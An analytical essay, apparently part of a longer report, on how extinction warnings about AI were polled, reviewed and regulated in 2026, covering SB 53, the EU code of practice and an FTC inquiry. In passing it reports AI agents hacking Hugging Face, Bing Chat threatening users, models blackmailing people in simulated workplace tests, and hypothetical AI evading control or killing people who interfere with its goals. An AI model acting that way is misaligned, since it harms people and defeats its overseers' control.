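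Newport asks why people who believe this keep building AI. He doesn't think AI agents based on language models can become superintelligent by themselves, but he considers some of them dangerous because companies give them hacking tools and let them run for days with few restrictions. He proposes that Anthropic and OpenAI stop developing the dangerous ones, and thinks they would lose almost no revenue. He also writes that the researchers had declared "no interest in stopping", but none of the posts he quotes says that, and Coxon had just stopped.

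Marks explained that companies continue because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Whether this is a good reason depends on what would happen if a careful company left. Suppose the risk is 10% while the company takes part. It should stay if leaving would put careless rivals in the lead and raise the risk to 12%, but leave if its presence makes the others hurry and its departure would lower the risk to 8%. Believing the risk is 10% doesn't settle which case applies. The company also makes this judgment itself, and it earns money by staying.

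A sincere belief of this kind does seem to require support for a slowdown that applies to everyone, and many employees had supported one. In July, more than 1,300 people at the leading companies signed a letter calling for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. A few days after Coxon's post, Amodei called on American AI companies to slow down together.

### One question since 2023

Pollsters had been asking Americans about extinction for more than three years before the warnings. YouGov (2023) asked how concerned, if at all, people were about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on ...". The table lists polls that used this or very similar wording.

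| Interviews | People | Very concerned | Somewhat concerned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 | 19% | 27% | 46% |
| 7–11 April 2023 | 1,000 | 18% | 28% | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 | 18% | 25% | 43% |
| 27 November – 3 December 2024 | 1,110 | | | 36% |
| March 2025 | | | | 37% |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 | 16% | 27% | 43% |

The November 2023 figures come from a second YouGov poll (2023), the late 2024 figures from MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*, and the two for 2025 from YouGov (2025).

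Concern therefore fell by about ten points after the first excitement over ChatGPT and then recovered. The recovery is less certain than the fall. The June 2025 poll had a margin of error of about four points. If March's was the same, the margin for the difference between them is

√(4² + 4²) ≈ 5.7 points,

which the six-point rise only just exceeds.

The two polls in April 2023 were a useful check on the method. In the first, people answered questions about AI overtaking human intelligence and read the phrase "profound risks to society and humanity" before the question about extinction. Critics suspected that this had primed them. YouGov removed those questions from the start of the second poll, let people say that AI could not possibly end humanity, and listed AI with eight other threats. The total was 46% in both polls.

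By September 2026, concern about AI ending humanity had split along political lines. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern had risen from 42% to 61% among liberals since 2023, but had barely changed among conservatives, from 45% to 44%. A national total would hide this difference.

### What the wording does

A different question can change a poll's result more than three years of news. In August 2025, two months after 43% had said they were concerned, YouGov asked 1,128 people to choose up to three causes that were "most likely to cause human extinction" (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Only 16% chose AI, fewer than chose nuclear war (55%), climate change (34%), pandemics or asteroids.

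Both results can be correct. Someone may be concerned about AI and still think three other things are more likely to kill everyone. People who say they are "concerned" may also mean that they expect something to happen, or only that it would be terrible if it did. In April 2023, 25% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about an alien invasion ending humanity, but when people had to choose the most likely causes of human extinction in 2025, 2% picked aliens.

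Naming a cause seems to increase concern as well. In the second poll of April 2023, 43% were concerned about the end of the human race in general, while 46% were concerned about AI ending it and 66% about nuclear weapons doing so. AI researchers made a similar mistake in the 2023 survey, when they gave a higher estimate for a narrower question about extinction than for a broader one.

Early in 2026, YouGov changed the question again and asked about "a technology" causing the end of the human race. The total was 41%, slightly lower than in June 2025, but respondents may have been thinking of nuclear weapons, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

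### The polls of September 2026

The London firm Public First polled 2,064 American adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September, starting five days after Coxon's post. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% called the risk that advanced AI could eventually destroy humanity "almost certain", 20% called it "significant" and 26% moderate. Another 22% saw a very small risk or none. The margin of error was 2.2 points.

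These answers then changed in the same ways as the warnings had. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) reported a judgment about risk as fear, and Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) reported it as terror. Nobody had asked the respondents whether they were afraid. The 63% also includes everyone who answered "moderate", and without them the total is 37%.

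In Politico's poll, about half of respondents thought that AI leaders who warn of extinction sincerely believe their warnings, while 26% thought they were trying to make their products look more powerful.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. The question covers much more than extinction, such as an AI emptying one person's bank account.

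Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, reported the highest figure of all. It found 38% of adults very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". The 73% total is 30 points above YouGov's in June 2025, but the claim that AI could potentially threaten survival is much weaker than the claim that it will end the human race. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to do harm and 33% chose AI agents acting by themselves.

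The same problem affects questions about what to do. In Politico's poll, 48% wanted to pause development because AI is already "good enough", and 31% wanted to continue. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 47% preferred to slow down, while only 30% wanted companies to stop building powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. Many people who want a slowdown would probably choose a pause if the only alternative were to continue. So CBS could report that Americans want to slow AI but not stop it, two days after Politico found more support for a pause than for continuing.

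Adding arguments to a poll question may affect the results less than changing the answer options. In April 2023, YouGov randomly gave people one of three questions about a six-month pause in some AI development. Support was 57% with no arguments, 61% when the question quoted technology leaders' fears, and 60% when it also quoted their critics.

### Whether the warnings changed opinion

The figures of 43% in 2025 and 63% and 73% in September 2026 each come from a different question, and no pollster published answers to the same extinction question from just before and just after 8 September. The figures therefore don't show whether Coxon's post changed public opinion.

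Even if matching polls from the spring and autumn showed that worry had grown, something other than the warnings could explain it. Over the summer, OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face and more than 1,300 employees had signed the letter about slowing AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave a gloomy interview a few days before Coxon resigned, and Amodei's call for a slowdown came out the day before Politico's interviews began. Liberals may also have become more worried for political reasons, since President Trump has dismissed the fears and promoted AI. The number of views is a poor guide to how many Americans saw the warnings, because one person can view a post several times and many viewers don't live in the United States.

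Quinnipiac did repeat one question. In September, 53% of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, little changed from March. This is some evidence against a large shift in general attitudes to AI, but people could become more afraid of extinction without changing their view of AI in daily life. The 64% figure in Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) comes from an October poll and measures yet another opinion.

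A pollster could have measured the effect by asking the same question of a few hundred randomly chosen people every day. Nobody in the sample would have known that Coxon was about to resign, so those who happened to answer on 6 or 7 September would be comparable with those who answered on 9 or 10 September. A jump between the two would probably be due to the news of that week. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 43% to 48%, the pollster would need about 1,550 people on each side:

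(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.43 × 0.57 + 0.48 × 0.52) / 0.05² ≈ 1,550.

Most of YouGov's polls on this question had fewer respondents. Interviewing the same people before and after would require a smaller sample and would show who had changed their minds. Another round in December could show whether the change lasted. Showing the posts to a random half of participants, as in the headline experiments, would isolate their effect better, but by mid-September many participants would already have seen them.

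### Likely, but not a priority

In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026), the magazine The Argument reports on a poll of 3,008 registered voters taken from 29 May to 3 June 2026. In the poll, 27% of voters thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues.

Voters who expected AI to end humanity were only slightly more likely than others to include it in their top two political issues. About 7% of the 27% who thought extinction likely did so, compared with about 5% of the remaining 73%. Those who thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two made up 25% of all voters.

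Saying that voters "don't care" about extinction is too strong. They had only two choices, and someone who can't pay the rent may put the cost of living first without being indifferent to extinction. The question about extinction also had no time frame. Someone who expects it in 200 years has little reason to base this year's vote on it, and someone who thinks no politician can prevent it may have no reason to.

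Some answers probably don't express a firm belief either. In April 2023, 18% of Americans told YouGov that the human race was at least somewhat likely to end within ten years. If that many people had really expected this, they would presumably have been saving less and making different plans. People can tell a pollster that extinction is likely without giving anything up, but when they are asked to choose two issues, they have to leave out others.

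Jain thinks the danger stays theoretical until voters see its effects in their own lives. He compares it with abortion, where polls before the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* didn't show how much the decision would hurt Republicans. His colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worries that it would take a crisis to make AI a priority. Voters who don't consider AI a top priority may still support rules for it. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development.

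## Standards and laws for public claims about AI risk

The safety standards those voters want would apply to AI systems. Separate standards cover claims about the dangers of AI, but most are voluntary, and the binding ones apply almost entirely to companies.

### Writing the International AI Safety Report

The governments at the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, England, started the International AI Safety Report. The British government commissioned the 2026 edition, according to *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, a news item from the sustainable-development institute IISD. Staff at the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a research institute in Quebec, form its secretariat. Yoshua Bengio chairs the project and is ultimately responsible for the text.

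More than 30 people wrote the 2026 edition. Outside specialists commented on early drafts. A combined draft then went to senior researchers, companies, civil society groups, and advisers nominated by 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN. The list of nominating countries includes China but not the United States. Reviewers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI also commented. Companies with a stake in the conclusions could therefore object to them but not veto them, because Bengio and colleagues decided which comments to accept.

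Bengio and his co-writers make no policy recommendations and say they aim to bring evidence together for policymakers. This is sensible, because whether a 1% risk of disaster justifies a costly rule depends partly on how people weigh safety against growth and freedom, and AI researchers have no special authority on that. Leaving out recommendations presumably also makes it easier for governments that disagree about policy to support the same project.

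The choice of topics still affects what readers worry about. The 2026 edition covers "emerging risks" from the most capable systems and leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the 2025 edition included. Someone who reads only the newer edition could wrongly conclude that scientists have stopped caring about those harms.

The IPCC has stricter rules for wording uncertainty than the AI report does, and it gives governments much more power. Its member governments agree on the outline of each report and nominate authors. Experts review the first draft, and experts and governments review the second. Separate review editors check that the authors have dealt with the comments. Government delegates then approve the summary for policymakers line by line, with authors present to make sure it still matches the science.

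This procedure is slow. A full round of IPCC reports takes five to seven years, and an assessment of AI from 2020 would be of little use today. Delegates can also weaken sentences they dislike. But a government that has approved a finding can't easily dismiss it later. No government has approved the findings of the AI report, and according to its disclaimer, the text does not necessarily represent the views of its chair or of the governments that supported it.

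### The United Nations panel

The UN General Assembly established a scientific panel on AI in August 2025, and its 40 members serve until February 2029, according to Minkara, who writes for the UN's information centre in Washington. The Assembly approved the members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against, Euronews (2026) reported. Most of the world's leading AI companies, whose products the panel will assess, are American.

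The Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence published its first output on 1 July 2026. Its *Preliminary Report* (2026) describes the panel's task as documenting scientific consensus and disagreements. According to the United Nations (2026), the main warning is that safeguards can't keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities. The first comprehensive report is due in 2027, so it is too early to judge how well the panel handles evidence.

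Bengio also co-chairs this panel with the journalist Maria Ressa (United Nations, *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel*, 2026). At least one other member, Teresa Ludermir, was a senior adviser on the International AI Safety Report. Because some of the same people worked on both, agreement between the two bodies doesn't count as two independent opinions.

### How much evidence should a rule need?

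In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill, writing that the state's approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science". The same year, Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University and 16 co-authors argued that evidence for the risks behind "highly committal" government policies should meet "a high evidentiary standard". *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes both statements and warns that such demands can stop governments from getting the evidence they ask for.

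Casper and colleagues argue that the existing evidence on AI risk is a biased sample. Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report explaining it. Some harms are also easier to measure than others. Researchers can easily spot a chatbot insulting an ethnic group, but they can miss subtler prejudice in the words it associates with that group. A good record can also mislead people about the risk of a rare disaster. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and Casper and colleagues consider those successes one reason engineers neglected safety warnings.

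Casper's team also compares today's arguments against AI regulation with those of the tobacco industry's defenders. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take no action on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". The team prints his words next to a 1990 argument against climate action and a 2024 letter against SB 1047, with the subjects blanked out, and asks readers to guess which is which, which is hard to do. But someone asking for evidence of an imaginary danger would use much the same words, so the resemblance is weak evidence about whether AI is dangerous. Also, by 1965 researchers had been counting lung cancer cases among smokers for years, while there are no similar cases to count for a loss of control over AI.

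According to Casper and colleagues, the 2024 article did not disclose the industry ties of five of its 17 authors, one of whom was a vice president at Meta. A note was later added that several authors had unlisted affiliations, but it did not name them. Members of the group have since declared such ties in their work. Readers should know about these interests and check the argument more carefully because of them, but it may still be right.

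The critique distinguishes between *substantive* regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, and *process* regulation, which limits how they do it. Banning a food ingredient, for example, is substantive regulation, while requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. Casper and his co-authors accept that poor evidence can be a legitimate reason to delay a substantive rule, though not always a decisive one. But they think poor evidence is a reason to adopt process rules, because these rules produce the missing information. They list 15 examples of process rules, including registration of powerful models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.

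A simple calculation supports the distinction. Suppose that a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. A ban that costs $10 billion and reliably prevents it is worthwhile, on expected costs alone, if the catastrophe is more than 1% likely. Now suppose that a reporting rule costs $20 million and has a one-in-ten chance of producing a warning that leads people to prevent the catastrophe. It is worthwhile if the probability is above

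$20 million / (0.1 × $1 trillion) = 0.02%.

The reporting rule therefore needs a probability only a fiftieth as high. The one-in-ten chance is the weak point, because it is invented here and would be a guess in practice too. If companies write reports that reveal nothing, or nobody reads them, the rule has no benefit, however high the probability is. Casper and colleagues recognize part of this problem, citing legal advice that warns companies against writing dangers down because an opposing lawyer could use the documents in court. This is one reason they want documentation to be compulsory and open to outside scrutiny.

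The two sides agree on several points. Supporters of evidence-based policy also cite tobacco as a warning, and want governments to require AI companies to disclose more about their safety practices and to protect outside researchers who test models. Bommasani and Stephen Casper both belong to the writing group of the 2026 International AI Safety Report. The two sides still differ on how strongly missing evidence should count against a drastic measure. Neither side offers a way to decide how much evidence would justify a pause in AI development.

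California's next bill, SB 53, stayed close to the common ground. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) presented a working group's advice to the state, and lawmakers then called the group's principles "sound" in the bill's findings. Newsom signed the bill a year after vetoing the earlier one. It consists mostly of process rules, such as requiring large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk.

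### California's ban on misleading statements

California's SB 53 also prohibits any "frontier developer" from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its frontier models or about how it manages that risk. Large frontier developers must not mislead anyone about whether they follow their published safety frameworks. A company is a frontier developer if it has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. It counts as large if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

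The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight
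- evaded the control of its developer or user.

Extinction through loss of control would easily exceed this threshold, but the ban covers only a company's statements about its own frontier models or its management of the risk. It does not cover a company's claim that "AI could kill everyone," which is about AI in general and perhaps about systems that nobody has built. The ban may also not cover a false claim about a model below the computing threshold.

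The California Legislature exempted statements only if they were both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. An executive isn't protected if they sincerely believe an absurd claim about a model's safety, or if they make a plausible claim they know is false. If a company's tests could not rule out that its model would help novices make a biological weapon, announcing that the model could not help them would be hard to defend as reasonable. The rule also covers exaggeration, so a company that invented a danger to make its model look powerful could break the law.

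The fines are small. The maximum is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for any developer the law counts as large. Lawmakers cut the maximum from $10 million and added the good-faith exception while revising the bill, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. Only the state's attorney general can sue. Smaller frontier developers must obey the ban too, but the law sets no fine for them if they break it.

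A commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, objected that a company's safest response is to stop talking about catastrophic risk. Large developers can't stop completely, because they have to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results with each new frontier model. But executives can say less in interviews, where people have sometimes been more candid than in official documents. The exception for honest and reasonable statements should make companies less likely to stay silent, though cautious lawyers may still advise it.

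### Scenarios and estimates for European regulators

The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies that offer the most advanced general-purpose models in the EU market. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out one way to meet the safety and security duties. The code is voluntary, and the European Commission (2025) allows companies to rely on it to comply with the law. A company that doesn't sign must show in another way that it complies.

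Companies that sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice agree to identify large-scale risks, develop scenarios of how their model could cause them, estimate the risks and decide in advance what level they will accept. They can express their estimates in words, such as "moderate", or in numbers. They must send a report on this work to the EU's AI Office before putting the model on the market, and assess the risks again at least once a year, according to *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a summary by the law firm BCLP.

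Unlike a story such as *AI 2027*, these scenarios are a company's examination of its own product, and regulators read them before most of the public has used it. The code therefore does little to control what a chief executive tells a newspaper, but it could help indirectly. If the executive publicly calls a risk negligible when the company rated it moderate in its report, officials will be able to notice the difference, though the public usually won't unless the company also publishes the estimate.

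### The American consumer protection inquiry

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. On 14 October 2026 it sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil subpoenas of more than 50 pages each. Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, reports that the agency wanted documents about security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that a spokesperson confirmed the agency was looking for possible consumer protection violations, in an inquiry that began in the summer. On 26 October the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, reports that an FTC spokesperson said people at other AI companies had received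 similar demands.

Investigators with both marketing materials and safety records could compare what the companies told customers with what the companies knew. The FTC tried this earlier when it demanded OpenAI's public statements about what its products could do and what risks they posed, as Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *FTC Investigates Possible ChatGPT Harms* describes. A subpoena is a request for evidence, not a finding that anyone broke the law.

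American regulators generally consider a claim deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. A false promise that a chatbot is safe for children fits this description well. On the day of the first subpoenas, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging that it misled users, including children, about its chatbot's safety. A warning that AI might end humanity is harder to call deceptive under this standard, because few people would buy a subscription in response to it. The case would be stronger if critics could show that a company had knowingly exaggerated the danger to sell its product.

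Politics may also affect the inquiry. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, co-chairs President Trump's task force on superintelligence, and Anthropic told investors that it expected disproportionate scrutiny from the government. But OpenAI also received a subpoena, and both companies had disclosed incidents that would interest any consumer agency.

### Employees and campaigners

Each of these standards and laws applies to a different group.

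| Standard or law | Whom it covers | What it requires | What supports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report and UN panel | Their own authors | A summary of evidence and disagreement | Scientific reputation |
| California's SB 53 | Companies that train models with more than 10^26 operations | No materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from those models or its management | Fines of up to $1 million per violation, for large companies |
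| EU code of practice | Companies that sign it | Scenarios and risk estimates, sent to the AI Office | The binding duties of the AI Act |
| US consumer protection law | Businesses | No unfair or deceptive practices | Investigations and lawsuits |

None of these rules clearly covers Evan Hubinger's estimate that there is a more than 10% chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade. SB 53 restricts the developer, and its text doesn't specify when an employee's post counts as the company's statement. Hubinger gave the number as his personal view. Even if a court treated the post as Anthropic's, it would be very hard to prove that an estimate he sincerely holds is false. His remark that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning a superintelligent AI is closer to what the law covers, because it describes how the company manages a risk and investigators could check it.

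SB 53 also protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious incidents when they report a "specific and substantial danger" or a breach of the law to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. This protection does not extend to posts on a social network. Jacob Coxon, who researched how to train models, probably wasn't in a protected job either. An employee who fears that AI will end humanity within ten years may also struggle to show that the danger is specific. The public warnings of September 2026 therefore had little protection under SB 53, although they did not obviously break any of its rules.

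These laws apply even less to campaigners. The AI Futures Project has not trained a frontier model and doesn't sell one, so publishing a frightening scenario with no evidence wouldn't violate SB 53 or the EU code. The same is true of the journalists who turned its most likely year into a prediction. American protections for free speech would make a broader law difficult to write. It would probably also be a bad law, because judges would have to decide whether 10% is the right probability of extinction, and people with reasonable but unpopular fears or doubts might keep quiet. The most widely read claims about AI risk are therefore subject mainly to voluntary standards, which editors and readers have to apply themselves.

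### Six tests for a public claim

The physicist who wrote Davila Montenegro (2026), *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, proposes such standards in response to Coxon's warning. He thinks the warning deserves investigation, but sees no basis for telling the public that extinction within four years is established science. He asks editors to keep words like "could" in headlines and to explain early in an article what kind of evidence supports an alarming claim. Together with the European code's requirement for scenarios and estimates, and the complaint about undisclosed industry ties, his advice suggests six tests:

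1. Does the claim name a clear event and a date?
2. Does it explain how the event would happen, or what would prevent it?
3. What type of evidence supports it?
4. How uncertain is the speaker?
5. What interests does the speaker have?
6. What would change the speaker's mind?

Claims that dismiss AI risks should meet the same standards as claims that warn of them. In a 2024 letter opposing SB 1047, Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress wrote that there was "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties or harmful weapons from advanced models. They also criticised the bill's "misplaced emphasis on hypothetical risks". Casper and colleagues quote both passages.

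Hubinger's claim does well on the first test because it specifies a clear event and a period ending in September 2036. It will still be hard to score, since survival until then would only slightly favour a forecaster who had said 1% over one who had said 10%. Lofgren and her colleagues name an event, mass casualties or harmful weapons, but no period. Their sentence describes the evidence available in 2024, so a newspaper that used it in 2026 to reassure people about the 2030s would be adding its own forecast.

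Hubinger explains only part of how extinction would happen. He expects trouble because people may build superintelligent AI before anyone knows how to align it. Davila Montenegro points out that predicting AI will have dangerous capabilities by a certain date is different from predicting that, by then, companies will deploy it, it will defeat safeguards and it will eliminate humanity. Each step needs its own argument, as in Carlsmith's chain, and Hubinger's posts omit most of those arguments.

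A claim that dismisses a risk also needs a mechanism, because it assumes that something will prevent the harm. In the passages from the letter, Lofgren and her colleagues do not say what would prevent it. They could have argued, for example, that attackers would struggle to obtain dangerous materials even with excellent instructions. Some proposed barriers are weaker than they look. A shortage of power might slow AI down, since data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024 and the International Energy Agency projected about 945 for 2030. But Davila Montenegro notes that better algorithms can do more with existing resources, and that a harmful system could use existing infrastructure.

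Hubinger says clearly that his number is a personal belief. He doesn't derive it from experiments, and no existing experiment could supply it. In June 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several companies had sometimes blackmailed people in simulated workplaces. The researchers had deliberately restricted the models' harmless options, so the tests showed a possible failure but not how often it would happen in real offices. Estimating a probability of extinction from these results would take many more assumptions.

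The lawmakers relied on "little evidence of harm," which may have been a fair description of the research in 2024. But that is weak support for calling a concern misplaced unless researchers have looked hard enough to find the harm. Researchers had barely begun looking in the case of biological weapons. The laboratory trial with 153 novices took place a year later, and even its result did not rule out that AI could double a novice's chance of success.

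Both claims express uncertainty poorly. "Above 10%" gives a minimum but no maximum, so Hubinger might mean 11% or 60%. Readers also can't tell whether he has a lot of evidence for his estimate or is mostly expressing ignorance. The word "little" in the letter allows for some evidence of danger, but "misplaced" suggests more confidence. Its signatories could have said how likely a catastrophe would have to be for them to support the bill.

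A news report of Hubinger's claim should mention that he leads a safety team at Anthropic and that the company was preparing to sell shares. His job might make him more worried than most researchers, because he spends his days on the problem, and the share sale might give him a reason to keep quiet or to make the technology sound impressive. Lofgren represents part of Silicon Valley, where technology companies employ many of her constituents, and the letter openly raised concerns about American competitiveness. Davila Montenegro wants editors to disclose such interests without treating them as proof of insincerity, and that is the right approach to both claims.

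Neither claim states exactly what would change the speaker's mind. Hubinger's worry about the missing plan suggests that a convincing plan would lower his estimate, but he doesn't say by how much or who would have to be convinced. Lofgren and her colleagues wanted scientific evidence, which could come from tests before any disaster. If they meant evidence of actual mass casualties, it could come only after the disaster that the bill was meant to prevent.

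Both sides could pass all six tests in a few sentences. An invented version of the warning might read: "I work on safety at Anthropic, which is preparing to sell shares. I think there is a 10–30% chance that AI will kill all humans by September 2036, because companies may build systems that nobody can control and those systems may kill us to stop us from interfering with their goals. This is my own judgement, and some experts put the risk below 1%. I would halve my estimate if independent researchers agreed that we had a reliable way to align a superintelligent AI."

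An invented version of the dismissal might read: "We represent California, where AI companies employ many people. We think there is less than a 1% chance that AI will contribute to a biological attack with mass casualties by 2030, because attackers would still lack the materials and practical skills. Few people have tested this, so we could be wrong. We would support the bill if a controlled trial showed that AI at least doubled novices' success in the laboratory."
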